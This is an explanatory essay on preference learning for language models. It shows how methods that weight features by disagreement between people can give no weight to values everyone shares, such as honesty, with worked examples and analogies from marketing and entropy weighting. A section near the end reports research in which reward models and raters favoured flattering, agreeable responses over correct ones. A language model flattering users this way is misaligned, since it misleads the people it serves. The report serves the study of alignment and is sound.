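# Why variance-based preference learning can silently ignore values that everyone shares

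## Reward models, weights and disagreement between people

Preference learning uses machine learning to infer what people want from the choices they make. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on it because nobody can write down in full what makes one answer better than another. The usual approach looks for a single set of preferences to represent everybody. In recent years many researchers have instead modelled how people differ, and some of their methods give most weight to the preferences that differ between people. These methods can miss values that nearly everyone holds, such as honesty or the avoidance of harm, because people hardly differ on them.

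### From comparisons to a score

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its responses and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses and learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Finally, they optimise the language model for that score. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, but it is still the stage where developers introduce preferences that are hard to specify.

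The judgements are mostly comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it. Some interfaces offer a scale, such as eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training. The chosen response only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be bad. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) lists the information that is lost: the reason for the choice, its strength, and whether the person was choosing for themselves or for the public good. A choice of an honest answer over a dishonest one therefore leaves the same kind of record as a choice of a formal answer over a casual one.

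The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

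Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change the probabilities. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.05 if the chosen response leads by three points, 0.69 if the scores are tied, and 3.05 if the rejected response leads by three points. Training adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty as small as possible.

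In the last step the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A second penalty keeps the result close to the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before this step. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal outcome in closed form:

new probability of a response ∝ reference probability × e^(β × score).

The number β sets how strongly optimisation favours responses with higher scores. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by one point, optimisation with β = 1 makes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β = 5 about 148 times as likely. Small errors in the score can thus become large differences in behaviour. If a property of responses has no effect on the score, optimisation does not directly favour or discourage it.

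### One person's weights

To describe how people differ, researchers usually break the score into parts. A feature is a measurable property of a response, such as its honesty, formality or length. A weight is how strongly that feature counts in one person's preferences. In the form that Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, the reward that person h gets from response A is the sum of weight times feature:

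r_h(A) = w_h1 · f_1(A) + w_h2 · f_2(A) + … + w_hd · f_d(A).

The features f are the same for everybody, and only the weights w carry the index h. In practice a neural network learns the features from data, so a given feature may match no word as tidy as "honesty". Putting this sum into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(h prefers A to B) = σ( Σ_k w_hk · [f_k(A) − f_k(B)] ).

If two responses are equal on some feature, that feature doesn't affect which one a person prefers, however much they care about it. For example, we can't learn how much weight a person puts on honesty from their choice between two equally honest answers.

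An ordinary reward model has no index h. It fits one set of weights to everyone's answers, and those weights can fail to match any person's preferences. Suppose one reader puts a weight of +2 on detail and another a weight of −2, and response A has one unit more detail than B. The first reader prefers A with a probability of 88%, the second with 12%. Together they choose A half the time, so the best single model gives detail a weight of zero and both responses the same score, even though both readers care strongly about detail. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) opens with much the same case.

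### Why one score disappoints

Disagreement of this kind is common. OpenAI screened the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and gave them detailed instructions, but they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness or near-ties. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) observes that most RLHF methods in effect treat all of it as noise around one true reward.

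*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw responses to everyday prompts that expressed different values, such as secular or traditional ones. Their preferences varied widely within every country. The English responses of 21 language models clustered in a small part of that range and matched only 41% of participants' preferences.

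Barreto and colleagues give a simple example in which 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while one that mixes the two answers in proportion disappoints everybody about half the time. If each person's preference is firm, a model that can adapt its answer to the person asking can satisfy everyone. They note that a single reward ignores the variance between people in the probability of preferring one response to the other.

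As the majority grows, the minority shrinks, and a single reward model's error for each of its members increases. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that a single reward model with no limits on its form reproduces the vote share on such a pair, here 60%. If everyone's preference is firm, that estimate is off by 40 percentage points for each member of the majority and 60 for each member of the minority. Optimisation then amplifies the majority's preference. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward lead of 0.41 points. With β = 10, and two answers that were equally likely to begin with, the finished model gives the direct one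 about 98% of the time.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove more generally that the gap between the single fitted reward and a group's own reward has a lower bound, which rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. In their experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and did not care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and did not care about sentiment. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored the preference for short ones, even though a short positive review would have suited both groups.

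Preference learning also loses information about how strongly people feel. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), a minority of low-income students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, the US government's aid for students in need, and preference learning gives their interest too little weight. Halpern and colleagues explain why with a result from voting theory. A Bradley-Terry reward model with unlimited data and full flexibility ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. This score depends mostly on how many people prefer a response and only a little on how strongly they prefer it.

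The same result is reassuring about values that people share, a point the literature on personalisation seldom discusses. If nearly everyone prefers honest answers to dishonest ones, honest answers win almost all such comparisons, and an ordinary reward model fitted to those comparisons will score them higher. The objection to a single score concerns features on which people differ, and pooling everyone's answers is close to ideal where they agree. Barreto and colleagues similarly say that when all users have the same preferences, a model that cannot tell them apart is often the better choice, because the extra flexibility of a model that can may require more data and has no benefit.

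The practical benefit of personalisation is less settled than the argument for it. Poddar and colleagues tested their method on two simulated users, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest. A single reward model built on GPT-2, a small older language model, predicted 49.8% of their choices, and the personalised version predicted 74.8%. The first result is weak evidence about single reward models in general, because the test set left out the pairs on which the two users agreed. When two equally represented users always give opposite answers, no single score can predict more than half of their choices on average. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, calls the empirical case mixed, because other studies find that models without personalisation often do as well or better.

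Even the best general-purpose model scored below 76% in every domain of *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict individual users' preferences. Modelling individuals is also not enough if the system averages the results at the end. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three classifiers of hateful and offensive posts, one of which had a separate output for each annotator. On posts that annotators disputed, all three matched the majority label about 70% of the time. According to the paper, pooling the separate outputs may have erased minority views that the classifier had learned.

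### Three ways to model the differences

Research on individual preferences has produced three broad families of method, and developers can combine them.

Some researchers seek out pairs of responses that annotators rank differently (disputed pairs) and drop pairs that all annotators rank alike (unanimous pairs). Poddar and colleagues filtered their data this way and also chose questions by how much the answers would reveal about a particular user. Zhang and colleagues prompted a model for sets of responses that represent diverse values, so that annotators would have something to disagree about.

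Others use variation in the data to find the features that distinguish one preference from another. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each comparison, finds the directions along which these differences vary most, and builds a separate reward from each direction.

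The remaining family fits per-user heads, small sets of parameters that each belong to one person and sit on top of a shared network. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) replaced the majority vote with a separate head for each annotator, for tasks such as detecting hate speech. In the reward models that Barreto and colleagues and Kang describe, the head is that person's list of weights.

Variance-based preference learning here means any method that selects or weights data or features by how well they separate people. Selection by disagreement does this directly. Feature extraction does it when the variation it picks up comes from differences between people. Per-user heads do it when the features they combine, or the answers that determine their weights, were chosen to tell users apart. All these methods depend on between-person variance, which is how much the weight on a feature differs from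 person to person.

People often disagree about length and writing style. Li and colleagues note that these same people may still share criteria such as truthfulness and harmlessness, and allow that a single reward for everyone may be a reasonable assumption for matters like factuality and safety. A method that learns from differences between people has plenty of signal about length and style but almost none about these shared criteria, so it is unclear what weight it gives to a value that everyone holds.

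## How a value held by everyone ends up with no weight

Simple arithmetic shows what happens to a shared value when a method looks only at differences between people. Take one feature, such as formality, and one person's weight on it. The shared part of that weight is the average over everybody, and the individual part is what remains once we subtract the average. In symbols, person h's weight on feature k is

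w_hk = m_k + u_hk,

where m_k is the shared part and u_hk the individual part. If the average weight on formality is 0.5 and one reader's weight is 2, that reader's individual part is 1.5. Across all people the individual parts average to zero, because the shared part already contains whatever they have in common.

To say how much a feature matters to a group, we need a measure that ignores whether people like the feature or dislike it. Squaring the weights before averaging them stops opposite preferences from cancelling out, and the mean squared weight then splits up neatly:

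mean of w² = m² + 2m × (mean of u) + mean of u² = m² + variance.

The middle term disappears because the individual parts average to zero, and the mean of their squares is the between-person variance. A feature can matter to a group because people share a preference about it, which makes m² large, or because they have strong preferences that conflict, which makes the variance large. A rule that relies on between-person variance ignores m². When everyone has the same weight on a feature, that variance is zero, whether the weight is 0.1 or 100.

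### Four people and three features

Suppose four people judge answers by their honesty, formality and length, with these hypothetical weights:

| | Honesty | Formality | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second person | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Third person | 3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Fourth person | 3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Shared part (average) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared weight | 9 | 1 | 0.25 |
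| Share of mean squared weight | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Between-person variance | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Share of variance | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Honesty makes up 88% of what these people care about when measured by mean squared weight. Measuring by variance instead reduces honesty's share to zero and raises formality's from 10% to 80%.

Now the first person compares an honest, informal answer with a false, formal one of the same length. The honest answer has one unit more honesty and one unit less formality, so it leads by 3 − 1 = 2 points, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 88% that this person prefers it. If we use only the individual part of each weight, honesty counts for 0 and formality still for 1. The honest answer then trails by one point, and its probability falls to 27%. We would then predict that someone who cares three times as much about honesty as about formality will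 choose the false answer.

The figures for the second person are the same. The third and fourth people dislike formality, so their individual parts still favour the honest answer, but only because it is informal. Their probability of preferring it drops from 98% to 73%, and the average across all four people drops from 93% to 50%.

### Four rules applied to the example

Several ordinary steps can delete the shared part, though few developers would do so on purpose. One is to multiply each weight by the feature's share of the variance, so that the features on which people differ most count most. The first person's weights of 3, 1 and 0.5 become 0, 0.8 and 0.1, and the probability for the honest answer becomes 31%. Rescaling the results afterwards can't restore honesty, because its weight stays at zero. Near agreement also causes the problem. If the four honesty weights were 3.1, 3.1, 2.9 and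 2.9, honesty would have 0.8% of the variance, and the probability would be 32%.

A developer might instead subtract the average person from each user to find out what is distinctive about them. This leaves the individual part, here 0, 1 and 0.5, which gives the probability of 27%. The result accurately describes what is distinctive about the first person, because their view of honesty doesn't distinguish them from the other three. Using that description as a reward is an error, which the developer can fix by adding the average back before scoring any responses.

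Principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising data with many variables, usually starts with the same subtraction of the average, called centring. It then finds the directions along which the data vary most, called components, and the analyst keeps the top few. In the centred weights of the four people, formality has a variance of 1, length 0.25 and honesty 0, so formality is the top component, length is second and honesty is last. The probability is 27% whether the analyst keeps one component or two. Without centring, the technique would rank these directions by mean squared weight, and honesty would come first with 88% of the total. Luo and colleagues also assume centred data, although their data describe pairs of responses, not people's weights.

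Joint fitting, by contrast, uses everyone's comparisons to find the individual weights that minimize the total penalty for wrong predictions. Variance plays no role in this. Suppose the first person prefers formal answers to equally honest informal ones 73% of the time. Only a lead of one point gives 73%, so the weight on formality must be 1. The same person prefers the honest informal answer to the false formal one 88% of the time, which takes a lead of two points. Honesty minus formality is therefore 2, so the weight on honesty must be 3. If the weight on honesty were zero, the average penalty on the second kind of pair would be 1.19 instead of 0.37, so training pushes the weight up. This calculation is the same whether or not the other three people agree.

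| Rule | Honesty | Formality | Length | Probability for the honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights of the first person | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 88% |
| Multiply by share of variance | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 31% |
| Subtract the average person | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Keep the top component of centred weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Fit all weights jointly to all comparisons | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 88% |

A model can therefore have separate weights for every user and still keep a value they all share, provided the developer fits those weights to comparisons in which that value affects users' choices.

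An experiment by Barreto and colleagues supports this, though only indirectly. They fitted a shared set of features and each person's weights together, and tested the method on simulated users who either liked (+1) or disliked (−1) each of 13 features, such as the length of a response or its number of adverbs. Users liked each feature with the same probability p. The shared part of each weight is 2p − 1 and the variance is 4p(1 − p), so the squared shared part and the variance add up to 1. At p = 0.5 the variance is 1 and the shared part is zero. At p = 0.9 the variance is 0.36, and at p = 1 it is zero, although users care about every feature equally strongly at all values of p.

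Joint fitting's predictions got better as p rose towards 1, whereas they should have got worse if it lost shared preferences. The improvement was small for models with 32 or more learned features, which already predicted well when users disagreed. However, all 13 features became shared at the same rate, so the experiment did not test the harder case of one shared value among several disputed ones.

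### Why the loss stays low

A model's loss is its average penalty over a set of comparisons, and developers rely on it to detect errors. It can detect a wrong weight only through pairs of responses that differ on the feature in question. When a person chooses A over B, the slope of the penalty with respect to the weight on feature k is

−(1 − P) × [f_k(A) − f_k(B)],

where P is the probability that the model gave to that choice. For two equally honest answers the difference in brackets is zero, so training has no reason to change the weight on honesty.

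When a formal and an informal answer are equally honest and equally long, the first person prefers the formal one with a probability of 73%. A model with the full weights and a model with only the individual parts both predict 73%. The second model also predicts the exact probability of each choice for every other pair of equally honest answers in the example, so no metric based on those pairs can reveal that honesty is missing from it.

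Pairs that differ in honesty reveal the fault, but a test set may contain few of them. Suppose 99% of the first person's test pairs differ only in formality, and the other 1% set an honest informal answer against a false formal one. On that 1%, the model with full weights correctly predicts the person's choice 88% of the time, and the faulty model 12%. Over the whole test set, accuracy drops only from 73.3% to 72.5%, and the loss rises from 0.580 to 0.588. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the accuracy (how far chance alone typically moves it) is about 1.4 percentage points, so this drop would look like noise.

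A test set of disputed pairs makes the fault even harder to see. One unit of honesty is worth 3 points to each of the four people, while one-unit differences in formality and length are together worth at most 1.5. So when two answers differ by one unit of honesty and by at most one unit on each other feature, all four people favour the more honest answer. A filter that keeps only disagreements will remove most of these pairs.

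### Variation between responses and uncertainty in estimates

Variance between people is easily confused with variation between responses. Even joint fitting cannot learn the weight on honesty if every candidate answer is honest. Including some dishonest answers in the comparisons fixes this.

That remedy doesn't help when the rule weights features by between-person variance. Developers could collect thousands of comparisons between honest and dishonest answers, but the four people would still value honesty equally, so the rule would still give it no weight. A developer who finds a weight of zero therefore needs to know whether the responses were all alike or the method discarded what people had in common.

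Developers estimate people's weights from a limited number of answers, so the estimates vary even when the true weights don't. Suppose the four people all have a true honesty weight of 3, but the estimates are 2, 4, 2.5 and 3.5. The variance of these estimates is 0.625. If the estimates for formality and length are exact, honesty now has a third of the total variance, and a variance rule will keep it.

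Honesty gets this weight only because of measurement error. With more answers from each person, the four estimates move closer to 3, their variance shrinks towards zero, and the rule gives honesty less and less weight. A small pilot study could therefore look fine while the full-scale system loses the value.

In their theory, Barreto and colleagues separate how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons from how much its average varies between people. Collecting more comparisons from each person reduces the effect of the first kind of variation, but only recruiting more people reduces the effect of the second. With a fixed number of comparisons, their bound on the error is lowest when each comparison comes from a new person. These variances indicate how well results from the people in the data will generalize to other people. They don't determine how much weight each feature gets,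 so low variance in the loss doesn't cause a shared value to be ignored.

### Determinant attributes in marketing

Market researchers have long distinguished between what matters to people and what decides their choices. Lindgren, in *The Convergent Validity of Selected Methods of Determinant Attribute Identification*, gives an example from a 1968 article by James Myers and Mark Alpert. Many car buyers consider safety important but see no major differences in safety between models, so it doesn't decide which one they buy. Researchers call an attribute "determinant" if it influences the choice. Armacost and Hosseini (1994) define determinant criteria as those that are both important and different across alternatives.

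Myers and Alpert's method asks people how important each attribute is and how much the brands differ on it. The researcher multiplies each person's two ratings and averages the results over everyone. Because the variation in this method is between brands, a value that all customers share can still get a high score if they believe that some brands do better on it than others.

Lindgren compared this method with three others in a study of 237 students and six fast-food chains in Kent, Ohio. The students ranked good food first of nine attributes in importance, and it also had the highest combined score, because they thought the chains differed on it. Fast service ranked third, but the students saw less difference between the chains on it than on any other attribute, and its combined score was the lowest of the nine.

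Discriminant analysis, another method in the study, is closer to variance-based preference learning because it finds whatever best separates groups of people. Lindgren used each student's combined scores to separate those who ate at the chains over seven weeks from those who didn't. Only special offers, such as coupons, were statistically significant at the 5% level, although the students had ranked them last in importance. Food quality and cleanliness, their top two, did not appear in the resulting formula. Lindgren urges caution, since only 31 students had not eaten at the chains. Special offers also appeared in a comparison of occasional and regular customers, but at a looser threshold and alongside three other attributes.

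Unlike variance rules, the two-question method records importance separately, so readers can see that car buyers care about safety even if it has a low combined score. In Lindgren's study, the scale for differences also ran from 1 to 6, so multiplying by it could never reduce an important attribute to zero.

### Entropy weighting in engineering and management

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing between alternatives, such as machines or building sites, scored on several criteria. Each criterion needs a weight. Lotfi and Fallahnejad (2010), in *Imprecise Shannon's Entropy and Multi Attribute Decision Making*, distinguish subjective weights, which come from the decision-maker's preferences, from objective weights, which come from calculation alone. Entropy weighting is an objective method. A review cited in *Sensitivity Assessment of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making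 Methods in Chemical Engineering Optimization Applications* (2024) found that it is frequently described as the most popular weighting technique in the field.

The calculation has three steps. If x_ij is the score of alternative i on criterion j, and there are n alternatives, then

p_ij = x_ij / (sum of all scores on criterion j),

E_j = −(1 / ln n) × Σ_i p_ij ln p_ij,

w_j = (1 − E_j) / Σ_k (1 − E_k).

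E_j is the entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread over the alternatives. If all alternatives have the same score, the entropy is 1 and the weight is 0. Suppose three cars score 5, 5 and 5 on safety, 2, 4 and 6 on comfort, and 4, 5 and 6 on fuel economy. Comfort gets a weight of 87%, fuel economy 13% and safety 0%. If the third car scored 4 on safety instead of 5, safety would get only 5%.

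Other objective methods also give no weight to a criterion when all alternatives score the same on it. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024) describes two that use the standard deviation or the variance of the scores instead of entropy. According to *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024), criteria that vary more get higher weights because the aim is to tell alternatives apart. *A New Decision-Making Method Based on Shannon Entropy Analysis* (2025) says that analysts can even remove a criterion when all alternatives have the same value on it.

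Al-Aomar (2010), in *A Combined AHP-Entropy Method for Deriving Subjective and Objective Criteria Weights*, credits a 1981 book by Hwang and Yoon with the idea that a criterion matters little when all alternatives perform alike on it. This is correct for a fixed list of alternatives. If every car scores 5 on safety, safety adds the same amount to every car's total and doesn't affect the ranking.

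These weights measure how well a criterion separates the alternatives, but readers can easily mistake them for measures of importance. Lotfi and Fallahnejad themselves write that a criterion is less important the closer its entropy is to 1. Zhu, Tian and Yan (2020) call the method's rationality questionable in *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making*. One of their objections, based on simulated choices between sites for a water source, is that too many zeros in the data distort the results.

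Supporters of the method accept a role for human judgement. Lotfi and Fallahnejad say that subjective weights may be preferable when reliable ones are available. Al-Aomar combines subjective and entropy weights when a decision-maker can give some preferences but not all. If the two weights are multiplied, a value with an entropy weight of zero still gets a combined weight of zero, however important people say it is.

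Old weights can become dangerous when the list of alternatives changes. Suppose a fourth car is added, with a score of 1 on safety, 8 on comfort and 7 on fuel economy. With the weights from the first three cars, it wins with 7.9 points against 6.0 for the next best. If the analyst recalculates the weights with all four cars, the weight on safety rises from 0 to 49%, more than any other criterion, and the unsafe car falls to third place.

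Entropy weighting can recover in this way because it depends on variation between alternatives. Recalculating the weights doesn't help a rule that depends on variation between people, even though a language model also keeps producing new alternatives, some of them false. The four people will still agree about honesty however many false answers they see, so its share of the variance will still be zero.

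## Deciding which values people really share

The four people in the example are all assumed to put a weight of 3 on honesty, but developers who want to protect the shared values of real users have to find out what those values are. They might leave a shared value off the list of protected values, in which case a variance rule may give it no weight, or include a value that only a majority holds and so impose it on everyone else.

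### Endorsement, weight and trade-offs

"Everyone values honesty" can mean that people endorse honesty in the abstract, that they give it similar weight when choosing between responses, or that they resolve its conflicts with other values in the same way. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Suppose two people both have a weight of 2 on honesty, but one has a weight of 1 on kindness and the other a weight of 3. Each has written a bad poem and compares two comments on it, one truthful but tactless and the other false but kind. The truthful comment has one more unit of honesty and one less unit of kindness. For the first person it scores one point higher than the false comment, so they choose it with a probability of 73%. For the second person it scores one point lower, and the probability is 27%. The two people value honesty equally, but they usually make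 opposite choices because they differ on kindness.

Dropping honesty from the list because users disagree about white lies would be a mistake. If we set its weight to zero, we would predict that the first person chooses the kind falsehood 73% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. Developers can protect the shared weight on honesty and let the weight on kindness vary from user to user. To do this, they need evidence that users give honesty similar weight. Knowing that users endorse honesty is not enough, but users don't have to agree on every trade-off, and such agreement would be much harder to find.

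This arithmetic also assumes that a person's weights are the same in every context. Someone may care more about honesty in medical advice than in comments on a poem. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, many people attached conditions of this kind to their wishes, for example by describing how a model should behave unless the user asks for something else. Each entry on the list should therefore include the contexts where it applies.

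### Values across cultures

The broadest evidence comes from research on the values people live by. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) combined surveys from 63 nations. Participants rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance), and the researchers grouped 45 of these values into ten types. The surveys covered representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 school teachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 students from 54 nations.

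Benevolence came first in all three sets of samples. It means being helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible towards people one knows well. Power, meaning status and control over others, always came last. A typical nation's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.92 with the average of the other nations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

These results compare values with one another, so they show more than whether people endorse each one. They are weaker evidence of how much individuals agree. The standard deviation for benevolence across the 13 nations is only 0.27, but it measures how much national averages differ, and people within a nation could differ far more. The benevolence score also averages honesty with four other values, and wanting to be honest with one's friends isn't quite the same as wanting honesty from a chatbot.

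The exceptions were all the black African samples and students in Fiji and the Philippines, who rated conformity highest and gave unusually little importance to independent thought. Ugandan students' ratings had a correlation of only 0.57 with those of the other nations. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that large, closely interdependent households make conformity more important. They also found signs that the questionnaire, which asks for numerical ratings of abstract ideas, worked poorly in six samples, including some from Nigeria and Uganda.

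Schwartz and Bardi's data show how a shared value can disappear when researchers look only at differences. Teachers in Singapore gave benevolence an average rating of 4.67, their second highest, but the average across all nations was 4.68, so the difference is −0.01. Tradition came only seventh in Singapore, at 3.58, but it was 0.56 above the international average, the largest difference of all. A profile of these teachers based only on differences would put tradition first and leave out benevolence. Schwartz and Bardi recommend comparing ratings with the international average to find what is distinctive about a culture, and this works well for that purpose. They also admit that researchers, themselves included, had looked almost exclusively at differences and so missed how much people agree.

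The anthropologists Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for shared moral rules in written accounts of 60 societies. They searched for moral judgements of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They found 962 judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, among whom stealing openly could be admired as a display of dominance, though seven other passages showed that the Chuuk also valued respect for property.

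This is strong evidence of endorsement, although the coverage is uneven. Respect for property appeared in the records of 54 societies, but fair division of disputed resources appeared in only nine. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held these values or how they resolved conflicts between them. They had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. Nearly all societies can therefore endorse the same values and still disagree about trade-offs between them. Honesty was not among the seven behaviours, so we can't tell from the study whether it belongs on a developer's list.

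### What people ask of AI systems

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It links what 1,500 people born in 75 countries said they wanted from AI to their ratings of real responses. Before using any models, participants rated how strongly they agreed that various qualities were important, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Participants disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect the user's own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

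If we count 50 as neutral, we can roughly apply the split between m² and variance to these ratings. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness average at least 36 points above neutral, and the shared part makes up at least 84% of their mean squared rating. For reflecting the user's values, it makes up about 2%. A rule that ranks qualities by variance would reverse the order, since the variance is 676 for reflecting the user's values and at most 256 for each of the other three. However, these are ratings of importance, not weights estimated from choices. The top of the scale also limits the spread, because people who care very much and people who care enormously both answer close to 100.

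Participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* sorted these answers by the values they mentioned and whether people were for or against them:

| Value | For | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | 276 | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
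| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |

Only 49% of participants mentioned truthfulness, though nobody asked for less of it. The rest may have taken it for granted, according to the paper. Their not mentioning it is therefore weak evidence of whether they value it. People with a postgraduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and Latin Americans about 13 points less likely. These gaps may only reflect what came to mind first, and might disappear if participants were asked directly.

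People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of a question, and others wanted unpopular claims that they thought models were suppressing. Their agreement was therefore partly on the word rather than its meaning, and a reward for "truthfulness" would have to favour one meaning over the others. Narrower entries such as "don't make up an answer" and "say when you are unsure" are safer because they leave less room for different readings, and many participants asked for them in nearly those terms.

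Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has asked members of the public to help write the principles used to train a model. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, only US citizens took part, so the exercise can't establish which values people elsewhere share.

### Disagreement about particular responses

People agree less when they judge actual responses than when they judge general principles. In DICES, a dataset from 2023, disagreement between raters counts as useful information about safety. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extended that work in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. About three people rated each response on a five-point scale, and in 85.3% of cases their ratings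 were not all the same.

That figure makes disagreement look greater than it is, because it counts a 4 and a 5 as disagreement. If three people chose points on the scale at random, at least two of their ratings would differ 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is a better measure, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each demographic group that Ali and colleagues examined. People therefore agreed more than by chance, but far from completely, even with others of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning.

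In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Ethnicity and political leaning had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, but they did affect ratings of emotional awareness, which were 44% higher among Black participants than among White ones and about 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) also found a gender difference in judgements of harm in the PRISM data. Ali and colleagues used unusually hard cases, since every prompt concerned gender and the responses came from a model without safety filters, so disagreement may be less common in ordinary conversations.

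These ratings also don't measure how much people care, because they concern the feature f rather than the weight w. Two people can care equally about avoiding toxic responses but disagree about whether a particular joke is toxic. The formula assumes that everyone sees the same features, so fitting it to their choices would wrongly give them different weights. To tell whether people differ in features or weights, developers can ask each person which response they prefer and which they find more toxic. If people nearly always reject the response they consider more toxic, they share the value even if they disagree about which responses are toxic.

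### Endorsing honesty and choosing flattery

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. The two often differ in PRISM. After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality had influenced their choice of response. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the importance the same people had given each quality beforehand. They also found signs that safety had only a weak effect on which model people chose.

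They offer several explanations for the mismatch. People may say they care about safety because it seems the right answer, or they may mean it but focus on something else when they choose. All the responses may have been unsafe, or the conversation may never have raised a safety question. Only the first explanation implies that people give safety little weight. If safety never came up, their choices contain no information about how much they value it.

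Flattery is a harder case because raters can choose it over an honest response. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters sometimes preferred well-written agreement with their own views to a correct response that contradicted them. Reward models trained on human judgements also sometimes scored the agreeable response higher. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* fact-checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user asked about COVID vaccine safety and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

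People who choose a false answer may not know that it is false. Suppose someone gives honesty a weight of 2 and flattery a weight of 1, and compares an honest answer with a false, flattering one. When they notice the falsehood, the honest answer scores one point higher and they choose it 73% of the time. When they don't, the answers seem to differ only in flattery, and they choose the honest one 27% of the time. If they notice one falsehood in four, they choose the honest answer 38% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices would estimate their weight on honesty at about 0.5 instead of 2.

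Their choices thus understate how much they care about honesty, and the developer can check this by showing the same pairs again with the errors marked. If people switch to the honest answer, they share the value but couldn't spot the errors. If they keep choosing flattery, the low weight is probably real, whatever they said in the survey. The user who asked about vaccines might care about honesty and still not switch, because someone who distrusts the correction still believes the false answer. Developers should therefore also ask whether people accept the correction.

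In PRISM, the same people stated their priorities and then rated many responses, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) points out, so researchers can use it to study part of this gap. Marking the errors would require new data.

### Who is missing from the samples

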